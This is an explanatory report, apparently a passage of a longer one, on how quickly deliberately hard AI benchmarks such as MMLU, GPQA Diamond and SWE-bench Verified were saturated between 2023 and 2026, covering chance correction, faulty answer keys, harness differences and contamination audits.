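# How quickly AI benchmarks built to be hard were solved, 2023 to 2026

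## What a deliberately hard benchmark is and how its fall is timed

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, faulty programs to repair or puzzles to complete, and the score is usually the percentage a system gets right. Many of the best-known benchmarks test language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply.

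A benchmark can rank models only while they score somewhere between 0% and 100%. As Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, points out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100%. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the highest attainable mark that it no longer separates them.

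Between 2023 and 2026, researchers built several benchmarks meant to stay out of AI's reach for years. Models largely solved most of them within one to three years. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes tests that were meant to last for years but saturated in months.

### Why researchers wanted harder tests

Models were already beating hard benchmarks quickly before 2023. They took about a year to pass the human baseline, the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions, on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language-understanding tasks. They passed the baseline on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as fast. In response, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much broader exam, which became known as MMLU. Students collected its 15,908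 multiple-choice questions from practice exams and other free material online, covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. At release in September 2020, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while the smaller versions did about as well as guessing. The designers expected the test to be "an enduring and informative goalpost".

Scores on MMLU rose faster than forecasters had expected. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for DeepMind's Chinchilla in March 2022, already above the 63.4% that experts had forecast for June 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published a news item titled *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). That December, Google's report *Gemini* (2023) gave the first score above 90%, for Gemini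 Ultra. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of eight years of scores, lists OpenAI's o1 at 91.8% in late 2024. o1 was an early reasoning model, meaning a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

By the first half of 2024, MMLU scores did little to show which model was better. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) found that the leading models of four companies all scored between 86% and 87%. It introduced a replacement with ten answer options per question instead of four, and scores dropped and spread out again. By early 2026, however, the top fifteen models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87% and 91.2%, according to Stanford HAI. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) interprets such omissions as often deliberate, but notes that a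 developer may also leave a test out because of cost or marketing.

### How designers make a test hard

Most hard tests of the period used the same kind of task, which Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes as text-only, easy to grade, and possible for human experts to finish in several hours. Designers had a few ways to raise the difficulty within those limits.

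One way to make a benchmark harder was to change who writes the questions. Students gathered MMLU's questions from existing material. For Humanity's Last Exam, a later and much harder collection, professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees wrote original questions in their own fields, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The exam's organisers also tested every candidate question on several then-current models and discarded those the models answered correctly.

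This filter guarantees a low score on the first day, which makes early progress harder to interpret. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of getting each of a thousand candidate questions right. It gets about 800 wrong, and those survive the filter. On a second run, the same model answers roughly 160 of them correctly, scoring 20% without having improved. Real questions vary more than that, but the organisers explain their own non-zero starting scores the same way, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

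Designers also reject questions that a web search can answer, such as "What is the boiling point of ethanol?" They may accept a question that describes an unfamiliar chain of reactions and asks for the structure of the end product, because the answer isn't on any web page.

Another approach is to keep test tasks in a private set, which designers leave unpublished so that developers cannot train models on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two such sets for the ARC-AGI tests, which consist of abstract puzzles. Organisers send the "semi-private" set to commercial models over the internet, with some risk of leakage, and use a fully private set to score competitions. In the newest version, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the public tasks serve only as a demonstration and deliberately leave out much of what the private ones contain. The puzzles are also hard because each one is new and knowing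 many facts helps little, though people without special training can solve them.

Finally, a test can use long pieces of real work. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) had models edit code to resolve bug reports and feature requests from twelve popular open-source Python projects. The codebases averaged 438,000 lines per task. They graded answers by running each project's own automated tests. They too gave the saturation of existing benchmarks as a reason for building a new one.

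Recommendations differ on how much room a new benchmark should leave for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and calls a test dead on arrival if they start at 80%. Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, would go further and write questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero.

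Evidence on which of these measures prolong a test's life is thin. In the largest study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R, then computed an index S = exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a 400-question test, their formula gives about 0.95; if the fifth scores 80%, it gives about 0.29. They found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more.

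The count of 29 depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 counts as 20. With all 400 counted, the 92-against-90 example drops from 0.95 to about 0.38. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question across their sample, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. Their comparisons between kinds of test are therefore more reliable than the total. Older tests and tests with fewer questions tended to be more saturated, and expert-written tests tended to be less saturated than others of a similar age. Private test sets made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, which is too few to show that keeping questions private doesn't help.

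### What a score means

The frontier score is the best score any AI system had reached on a benchmark by a given date. It never falls, because a weaker new model does not change the record.

The chance level is the score that random guessing would get. It is 25% with four options per question, 10% with ten, and close to zero when the system has to write out a number or a proof. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU was about 19 points above chance.

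Human baselines need more care, because one test can have several. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues measured 34.5% for crowd workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and estimated 89.8% for experts. The expert estimate used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where an exam published one and an educated guess where it did not. GPT-3 beat the crowd workers on the day the test came out, but no model passed the expert estimate for more than three years. Passing a human baseline also doesn't mean a test is saturated. Models beat GLUE's baseline within a year, but *From BERT to Frontier Agents* finds that the test kept separating models for about two years.

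Every model is tested through a harness, the software that gives it the task, stores its notes, runs its tools and collects its answer. The tools may include web search and code execution. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers tests careful arithmetic in a model without tools, but a model that can run code can do it with one line of code.

Differences in set-up can outweigh differences between models. On SWE-bench, Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks when a keyword search chose which files it saw, and 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the real fix had changed. On MMLU, Google's Gemini Ultra reached its record 90.04% by writing out 32 worked solutions per question and giving the majority answer if enough of them agreed, or a direct answer if not. In the usual set-up, where the prompt opens with five solved examples and the model answers once, it scored 83.7%,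 below GPT-4's 86.4%. With the 32-solution method, GPT-4 scored 87.29%. Comparing GPT-4's 86.4% with Gemini Ultra's 90.04% suggests a gain of 3.6 points in nine months, but the like-for-like change was a gain of 2.75 points with 32 solutions and a loss of 2.7 points with the usual method. Scores with and without tools, or under different harnesses, are therefore separate series, and no line should join them.

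Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It can raise a model's score without any gain in ability. Estimates of its extent vary widely. OpenAI checked 1,000 randomly chosen examples per benchmark against GPT-4's training data and estimated the overlap for MMLU at about 0.6%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) scanned 513 MMLU questions for matching text and flagged 13.8%. In a second experiment, on 100 questions, it replaced direct wording with indirect references, and the scores of six models fell by 7 points on average. Some of that drop may come from memorised wording and some from the new versions being harder to follow.

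The last complication is answer-key errors, which are mistakes in a task's reference answer, wording or grader. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU's questions are faulty, based on a check by 14 experts of 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects. Some questions had two right options or none, some had lost part of their text in copying, and some had the wrong letter in the key. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions were faulty.

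Errors like these lower the attainable maximum, the score that a perfect system would get. If the key is wrong on ten of a test's 100 questions, a perfect system answers all 100 correctly but scores 90%, because the grader marks those ten wrong. In general the maximum is 1 − e(1 − g), where e is the share of faulty questions and g is the chance that a correct answer matches the key on one of them. When the key is plainly wrong, g is zero. If all ten faulty questions instead had two right options and the key listed only one, g would be about a half and the maximum about 95%.

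MMLU's error rate of 6.49% puts its maximum score at around 93.5%, so o1's 91.8% left less than two points to gain. A score above the maximum would be a warning sign, because a system can get there only by reproducing mistakes in the answer key. Gema and colleagues saw a hint of this on a smaller scale in professional law and formal logic, where models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better, which suggests that they had memorised some answers.

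### The clock

This report times each test from the day of its public release and uses the best score at release as the starting point. It then records when the frontier score passed 50%, when it passed the human baseline, and when it reached about 90%. Each score is dated to the day it was published.

A test separates models well around the 50% mark, far from both the noise near zero and the crowding at the top. The 90% mark is a convention. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also treats a benchmark as saturated above 90%, whereas *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) uses an 80% threshold. The 90% mark suits tests with a modest number of errors, because little room remains above it. Where known errors push the highest attainable score below 90%, the distance to that lower maximum matters instead.

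Timing for MMLU starts at its release in September 2020, with a score of 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a model with extra training on other question-and-answer sets, scored 48.9% but belongs to a separate series. Scores had passed 50% by March 2022 at the latest, when Chinchilla scored 67.6%. In the series with 32 solutions per question, Gemini Ultra passed both the expert baseline and 90% in December 2023, 39 months after MMLU's release. In the series with five examples and a single answer, the best score at that date was still GPT-4's 86.4%, below both marks.

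## GPQA: graduate-level science questions

MMLU's questions came from practice exams that anyone could find online. In November 2023, David Rein and seven colleagues from New York University and the AI company Anthropic released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". "Google-proof" means that a capable person from outside the field usually gets the answer wrong even with a search engine. The main set has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four answer options.

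Rein and colleagues built GPQA mainly for research on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An experiment on this needs questions whose answers the researchers know but the human supervisor cannot work out alone. The researchers can then measure whether the supervisor does better with help from a model that is sometimes wrong. If the supervisor could find the answer on a web page, the experiment would not test oversight.

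The *GPQA Diamond* results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models, reproduces one of the easier questions. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver must pick the energy difference that lets an observer tell them apart clearly: 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A state with lifetime τ has an energy spread of about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The spread is roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state and a tenth of that for the other, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough. Someone outside the field can find the formula online in seconds but will have a harder time seeing that the question calls for it.

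### How Rein and colleagues made and checked the questions

Six people worked on each GPQA question. An expert who held or was pursuing a PhD in the field wrote it, and a second expert in the same field answered it and commented. The writer revised it once, and a third expert answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. Experts earned almost $100 an hour on average, each question took about two hours of paid time, and the whole collection cost about $120,000.

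*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that experts scored 65% on GPQA and non-experts scored 34%. The non-experts had large bonuses for correct answers and spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

An expert may answer a question wrongly because the question is faulty or because the expert made a mistake. Rein and colleagues read all the experts' responses and found that in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had described making a mistake. Counting those answers as agreement raises the rate from 65% to about 74%. Up to 26% of the questions they collected could therefore be faulty, though some of the remaining disagreements were probably expert errors.

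### The Diamond subset

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that passed a stricter filter. For each question, both expert validators had to answer correctly, or one had to answer correctly and the other make a demonstrable mistake. At most one of the three non-experts could answer correctly, so the non-experts' score on Diamond cannot exceed one third.

The expert baseline on Diamond is less certain. LabIndex, a site that summarises benchmarks, gives 81.3% for the expert validators, which is below 100% because of the allowance for demonstrable mistakes. That figure is probably still too high for other experts, because the validators' own correct answers decided which questions stayed in. Suppose experts have a 70% chance of getting each question in a pool right, depending on which facts they happen to know. If the designers keep only the questions that both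 validators got right, the validators score 100% on those questions, but a new pair of experts would still average 70%.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes recruiting new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and a news report excerpted by Human Progress puts their score at just under 70%. That is a better baseline for Diamond than the familiar 65%, which is the expert score on the unfiltered collection. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from another independent tester, nevertheless applies the 65% figure to the 198 Diamond questions.

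### Correcting for chance

If a system knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among the four options on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. Solving for k gives an adjusted score of (score − 25)/75, where score is the raw percentage.

GPT-4, the best model in Rein and colleagues' tests, scored 39%, compared with 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 19%, 53% and 12%. The correction lowers GPT-4's score from three-fifths of the experts' to about a third, but GPT-4 was still ahead of the non-experts when the test came out.

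The formula assumes that a system either knows an answer or guesses among all four options, but models often have partial knowledge. A model that always rules out two wrong options and then guesses would score about 50%, which adjusts to 33%, though it never knows an answer. Some models score below chance. In Epoch AI's runs, the small model Mistral 7B scored 14%, or minus 15% after correction. Epoch AI attributes such scores to models misunderstanding the question format.

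### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table gives the best or near-best single-answer scores on Diamond at each stage.

| Model | Released | Raw score | Corrected for chance | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 39% | 19% | GPQA's designers |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 43% | 24% | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 48% | 31% | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 56% | 41% | Epoch AI |
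| o1 | September 2024 | 77.3% | 70% | OpenAI |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% | 83% | Epoch AI |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 89% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 94% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | 95% | Artificial Analysis |

The testers used different prompts and settings, so small differences between rows from different testers mean little. Epoch AI later ran the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on Diamond and measured 33%, with a standard error of about 3 points, compared with the designers' 39%. OpenAI, which tested o1 at its highest setting for thinking time, reported a score about four points, or eight questions, above the 73.2% that Vals AI measured.

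Vals AI's list also covers most of the period with one method, so the rise in scores was not caused by switching testers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, scored 50.3%, o1 scored 73.2%, its successor o3 scored 84.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.5%.

Generous self-reporting does not explain the high scores either, at least up to 2025. Epoch AI compared published Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own runs. Seven of the scores came from the developers, and the eighth, for a Mistral model, came from an outside tester whose result Mistral endorsed. The largest overstatement was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and no gap was statistically significant. But the standard errors were two to three points, so the comparison would probably miss inflation of three or four points.

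Before o1, scores rose with the amount of computation used to train a model. Epoch AI found that above about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, each tenfold increase came with about 12 more percentage points. OpenAI then went from the 50.6% it reported for GPT-4o to 77.3% with o1, a reasoning model. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken roughly 170 times as much training computation.

The frontier score on GPQA passed 50% about seven months after the benchmark's release, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and passed the recruited PhDs' score after ten months, with o1. It passed 90% after 24 months, with Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 18 November 2025. That fits the view of Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, he argues that GPQA was "only really saturated in winter of 2025" and counts two years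 as a success for a test designed before reasoning models. On MMLU, the frontier score took 39 months to pass 90%.

Correcting for chance makes early progress look slower and o1's jump look bigger. An adjusted score of 50% corresponds to 62.5% raw, which no model in the table reached before o1, so that milestone moves from seven months to ten. An adjusted 90% corresponds to 92.5% raw, which moves the last milestone from November 2025 to February 2026. Between GPT-4 and o1, the raw score doubled, while the adjusted score rose by a factor of 3.7.

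Comparing error rates avoids the problem, because correcting for guessing multiplies every error rate by four-thirds. GPT-4 got 61% of the questions wrong, and o1, released eighteen months later, got 22.7% wrong, a 2.7-fold cut. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in early September 2026 according to The Next Web (2026), gets 3.7% wrong, a further sixfold cut in two years. The error rate fell proportionally faster after o1 than before it, although progress in raw scores seems to slow sharply after o1.

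By then GPQA could barely separate the top models. Vals AI had stopped running it on new models, and the top ten on its final list, dated 1 September 2026, were within 2.3 points of each other, or four to five questions. That list scores about 0.97 on Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index, where 0.7 is the threshold for high saturation. If every question is counted, the index drops to about 0.64, which is below the threshold. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1% on its "Max" setting and 96.3% on "Xhigh", a gap of less than half a question.

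### Faulty questions and the attainable maximum

Whether the last few points on GPQA Diamond are worth pursuing depends on how many of its questions have a wrong answer key. Rein and colleagues' reasoning leaves a wide range. At least 74% of the questions should be sound, since experts agreed with the key at that rate before filtering, and the filter should push the share much closer to 100%. But experts can still agree with a wrong key, for example by choosing the matching letter for the wrong reason.

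*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched several benchmarks for official answers that might be wrong. Item response theory, a statistical method long used on school exams, estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. The audit ranks a question near the top when the pattern of models' answers fits another option better than the official one. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it covered (3.6%), compared with about 4.6% of all 19,164 questions in the study.

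On the six flagged Diamond questions, weak models answered almost at random and strong models converged on the same "wrong" option. Either a wrong answer key or a well-made trap would produce this pattern. The audit treated the GPQA keys as correct because non-experts could not determine which explanation was right. If all six keys are wrong and the same error rate holds for the other 33 questions, a perfect system would score about 96.4%. If all six questions are traps, the audit gives no reason to put the maximum below 100%.

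According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that a higher share of the questions, about 8%, may be invalid. A system that answered every valid question correctly but never matched the answer key on an invalid one would then score 92%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, so if the 8% estimate is right, it must have matched the key on more than half of the invalid questions.

Some faulty questions still lead an expert to the intended option. One GPQA physics question asks for the Kraus operators of a quantum state. These operators describe how noise or some other process changes a state, so a state doesn't have any, and one of the coefficients is also wrong. An expert validator who got the question wrong called that a careless mistake and accepted the key, explaining that a solver could have found the answer by checking which options met the conditions for Kraus operators. A physicist who contacted the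 designers after the release also judged the keyed answer to be right, despite the errors. Matching the key on a question like this takes some skill at guessing what the writer meant, and as scores near the maximum, more of any further gain comes from that skill.

High scores on GPQA could come from contamination rather than ability, because the questions have been public since 2023. Even so, the scores make the most severe criticism of the benchmark hard to accept. *Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a self-published audit, alleges "severe scientific insolvency" in GPQA Diamond. If a large share of the official answers were wrong, models from several competing companies could score above 93% only by having learned the wrong answers or by making the same mistakes as the question writers. Unless memorisation is widespread, the highest attainable score is probably about 96% or a little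 higher, so the best models have almost no room to improve on this benchmark.

### What "PhD level" meant

OpenAI announced in September 2024 that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. The model scored 77.3%, or 78.0% when it answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was used, while the PhDs OpenAI had recruited scored just under 70%. In the announcement, OpenAI did not state how many experts took part, how long they had, how they scored in each field, or whether each answered only questions in their own field.

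The field matters a lot, because o1's lead came mostly from physics.

| Field | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

These scores are consistent with the two models' overall scores only if Diamond has about 86 physics questions, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, so the gain in biology is one or two questions. In chemistry, the largest field, o1 scored below the PhDs' overall average. It may still have beaten the chemists among them if they found the chemistry questions harder than the physicists found the physics ones, but nobody can tell without human scores by field. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

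By late 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3%, well above both human baselines, the recruited PhDs' score and the validators' 81.3%, which selection had inflated. Models are also much faster. Rein and colleagues' budget allowed an expert roughly 15 minutes to check a question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took an average of 66 seconds per question in Vals AI's runs, at a cost of about nine cents. No single person is the right comparison for a model that answers questions in all three sciences, because a physicist answering chemistry questions is a non-expert, and non-experts with a search engine scored 34%.

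Burnham thinks a high GPQA score shows that a model can solve other self-contained, graduate-level science problems, but that the test was never meant to measure how much this helps a working scientist. Tom Adamczewski, a research engineer at Epoch AI, expected more. He recalls in the same episode that if someone had said in 2020 that AI would answer questions like these, the natural prediction would have been much larger effects on the economy and society than the world saw when models scored about 50%.

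## SWE-bench: real software repairs

Jimenez and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, released SWE-bench in October 2023 with 2,294 tasks. The tasks are repairs that programmers had already made to working software, so SWE-bench scores are better evidence of the ability to do paid work than scores on GPQA, whose questions were written for the test.

Two later versions have largely replaced the original. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset of 500 tasks, in August 2024. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released the harder SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. Each version has its own series of scores.

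### How a task works

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can file an issue to report a bug or request a feature. To resolve the issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, often with new automated tests to check it. If the project's maintainers approve the change, they merge it.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from the benchmark's twelve Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests on the code before and after each repair and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing.

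The model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the code as it stood just before the human repair. It writes a patch, a file that lists the lines to delete and add. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests that failed on the old code must now pass, which shows that the patch fixed the problem. Tests that already passed must still pass, which shows that it broke nothing else. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unresolved.

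One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A function that reads formulas crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the issue includes that input and the error. The hidden test checks that the function returns the right expression, so any correct repair passes.

### The first year: from 2% to 20%

In the first experiments, models could not explore the code. A keyword search picked some files, and the model wrote its patch in a single reply. In almost half the tasks, a search limited to 27,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) found none of the files that the human repair had changed. Claude 2 got the best score of any model, 1.96%, when it was given 13,000 tokens of code. With 50,000, its score fell to 1.22% because it struggled to find the lines that mattered. More than half of its patches failed before any test ran, because the grader could not apply them to the code.

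Scores rose once developers built harnesses that let a model open files, run commands and test its own changes. SWE-agent, an early example, resolved 12.5% of tasks, according to *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). By 5 August 2024 the record was 20%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Much of the gain came from better harnesses. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early search-based harness and 28.3% with a later one.

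### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI used SWE-bench to track how well its models could work without supervision, and its staff found that some tasks were nearly impossible. In one, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its "copy" option. The hidden test required the repaired function to print a warning that the option would be removed. The warning had to use the exact words the programmers had chosen while discussing the pull request, which a model that saw only the issue could not have known.

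To find the fair tasks, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers, who checked 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and how unfair the tests were. A 2 or 3 from any one reviewer was enough to reject the task. The reviewers judged 38.3% of the issues too vague and 61.1% of the test sets likely to fail valid repairs, and rejected 68.3% of the tasks overall. That left about 540, from which OpenAI took 500.

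The 500 remaining tasks were mostly small. Reviewers estimated that a developer who knew what to do would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of them and more than an hour for only 45. Deng and colleagues later counted 161 that required changing only one or two lines.

GPT-4o, run with the open-source harness Agentless, scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. Verified's easier mix of tasks explains part of the difference. But scores also rose within each difficulty band, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

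SWE-bench Verified has no human baseline. The reviewers estimated how long each repair would take, but nobody measured how many repairs people complete under the test's conditions. OpenAI expected a typical engineer to score below 100%.

### Scores on Verified, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the table's rise from 74.9% to 80.9% over the six months before February 2026. The July 2025 score comes from the SWE-bench website. The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.

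| Published | Model or harness | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, a harness of 100 lines of Python | 65% | SWE-bench |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, run by its developer | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, run by its developer | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, run by its developer | 93.9% | Anthropic |
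| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, run by its developer | 95.5% | Anthropic |

These rows use different harnesses, and one uses fewer tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and developers commonly left out tasks that would not run reliably on their machines. GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5% if it had failed all 23 missing tasks and 76% if it had solved them all, so it trails Opus 4.5 by five to nine points. Epoch AI's own scores for the same models rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its harness and raised its limits on how much text a model could use.

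The frontier score had passed 50% by July 2025, within 11 months of release. It passed 90% in April 2026, almost 20 months after release, compared with 24 months for GPQA Diamond.

Just before that, progress seemed to have stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.6%. A commenter in the forum thread *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had used Verified scores to estimate the length of tasks models could handle, but had not published the results because scores seemed to level off well below 100%. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6 and scored 13 points higher.

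### OpenAI's audit

During the plateau, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. It examined the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

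In 49 of those, the tests required details that a valid repair need not share. One task is to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, which is not named in the issue. A repair that does the same job with a different function name fails before any test runs.

In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task did not describe. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three separate problems with one function, but the task described only one of them. The tests covered all three, so models often made the requested repair and still failed. The remaining seven or so had other faults.

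The engineers did not examine the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. Those tasks probably have fewer faults of this type, since a test that rejects valid repairs makes a task harder to pass, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and if they were all impossible, no system could score above 83.6%.

Later models scored well above 81%, so the plateau there was not a ceiling set by faulty tasks. Mythos 5 fails about 22 tasks in an average run, so even if all of those are among the 82 faulty tasks, it still passes about 60 of them. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty, but even a 5% rate implies a maximum score of 95%, slightly below Mythos 5's 95.5%. Many of the faults must therefore make a task unfair but still passable. For example, a model can guess that a function that gets an annotation is called get_annotation,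 or recall the name from its training data.

The second half of the audit looked for such memories. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. One task came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a new option, edit_only, that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this option around version 4.1.

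OpenAI then had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the reference repair and up to 15 turns to draw out details, and a separate model judged how much each answer revealed.

All three models reproduced some repairs or task descriptions. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one issue, about a login function that queried the database when the username was missing. It wrote out the repair, including a check for a missing password, which is not in the issue's title. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from code that the repair had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the changed lines when given only its identification number.

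OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software work. It stopped reporting scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### How much memory could explain

Contamination was likely from the start. Jimenez and colleagues took every task from public code, so a model may have been trained on the repair, the release notes announcing it, or a later version of the project containing it. They checked for this in 2023 by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year. When given the right files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They found the result reassuring, but a modest effect would be hard to see at scores that low. OpenAI also warned of probable contamination when it released Verified.

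If a model would resolve a share p of the tasks by its own skill, and memory lets it resolve a share c of the tasks it would otherwise fail, its score is p + c(1 − p). For memory to raise a score from 60% to 70%, it would have to let the model resolve 25% of the tasks it would otherwise fail.

If memory alone explained the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on Verified, with no improvement in skill, the later model would have to solve from memory 24% of the tasks that the earlier model failed. That is plausible, since the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the set, about the size of the whole six-month gain. But GPT-5 may have solved some of those tasks too, so they may not be the same tasks that produced the gain.

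For memory to explain the rise from 33.2% to 74.9%, it would have to turn 62% of the failures into successes, which is much harder to believe. The issues and repairs were already public when OpenAI trained GPT-4o, so later models gained no new access to them, although larger models can remember more. OpenAI showed that its models could recall some repairs when an interrogator pressed them, but did not publish how many tasks this covered or how often models use such memories in ordinary work. The audit is good evidence against reading much into the last few points gained before February 2026, but weak evidence against the earlier rise.

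Memorisation alone could explain the rise from 80.9% to 93.9% only if it accounted for repairs to 68% of the tasks previously failed. Anthropic screened its results for memorised repairs. According to an online summary of the system card, a Claude model rated the probability that Mythos Preview had copied each patch. The rating counted verbatim code and distinctive comments but ignored overlap that any competent programmer would produce. According to *Section 6*, another page of that summary, the gains held at every threshold for discarding suspect patches.

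The screen probably rules out wholesale copying as the explanation. It is less likely to detect a model that remembers a single name, such as edit_only, and writes the rest itself. On tasks with overly specific tests, remembering one name can be enough to pass.

Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, it also left out tests that pass bad repairs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) generated tougher tests and ran them on patches that had already passed. About one in five were wrong. Nearly half of the wrong patches had faulty logic that happened to work on the tested cases, and 29% repaired the reported case but missed related ones. If one in five passing repairs were wrong for a model that scored 80%, only about 64% of its repairs would be correct.

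### SWE-Bench Pro

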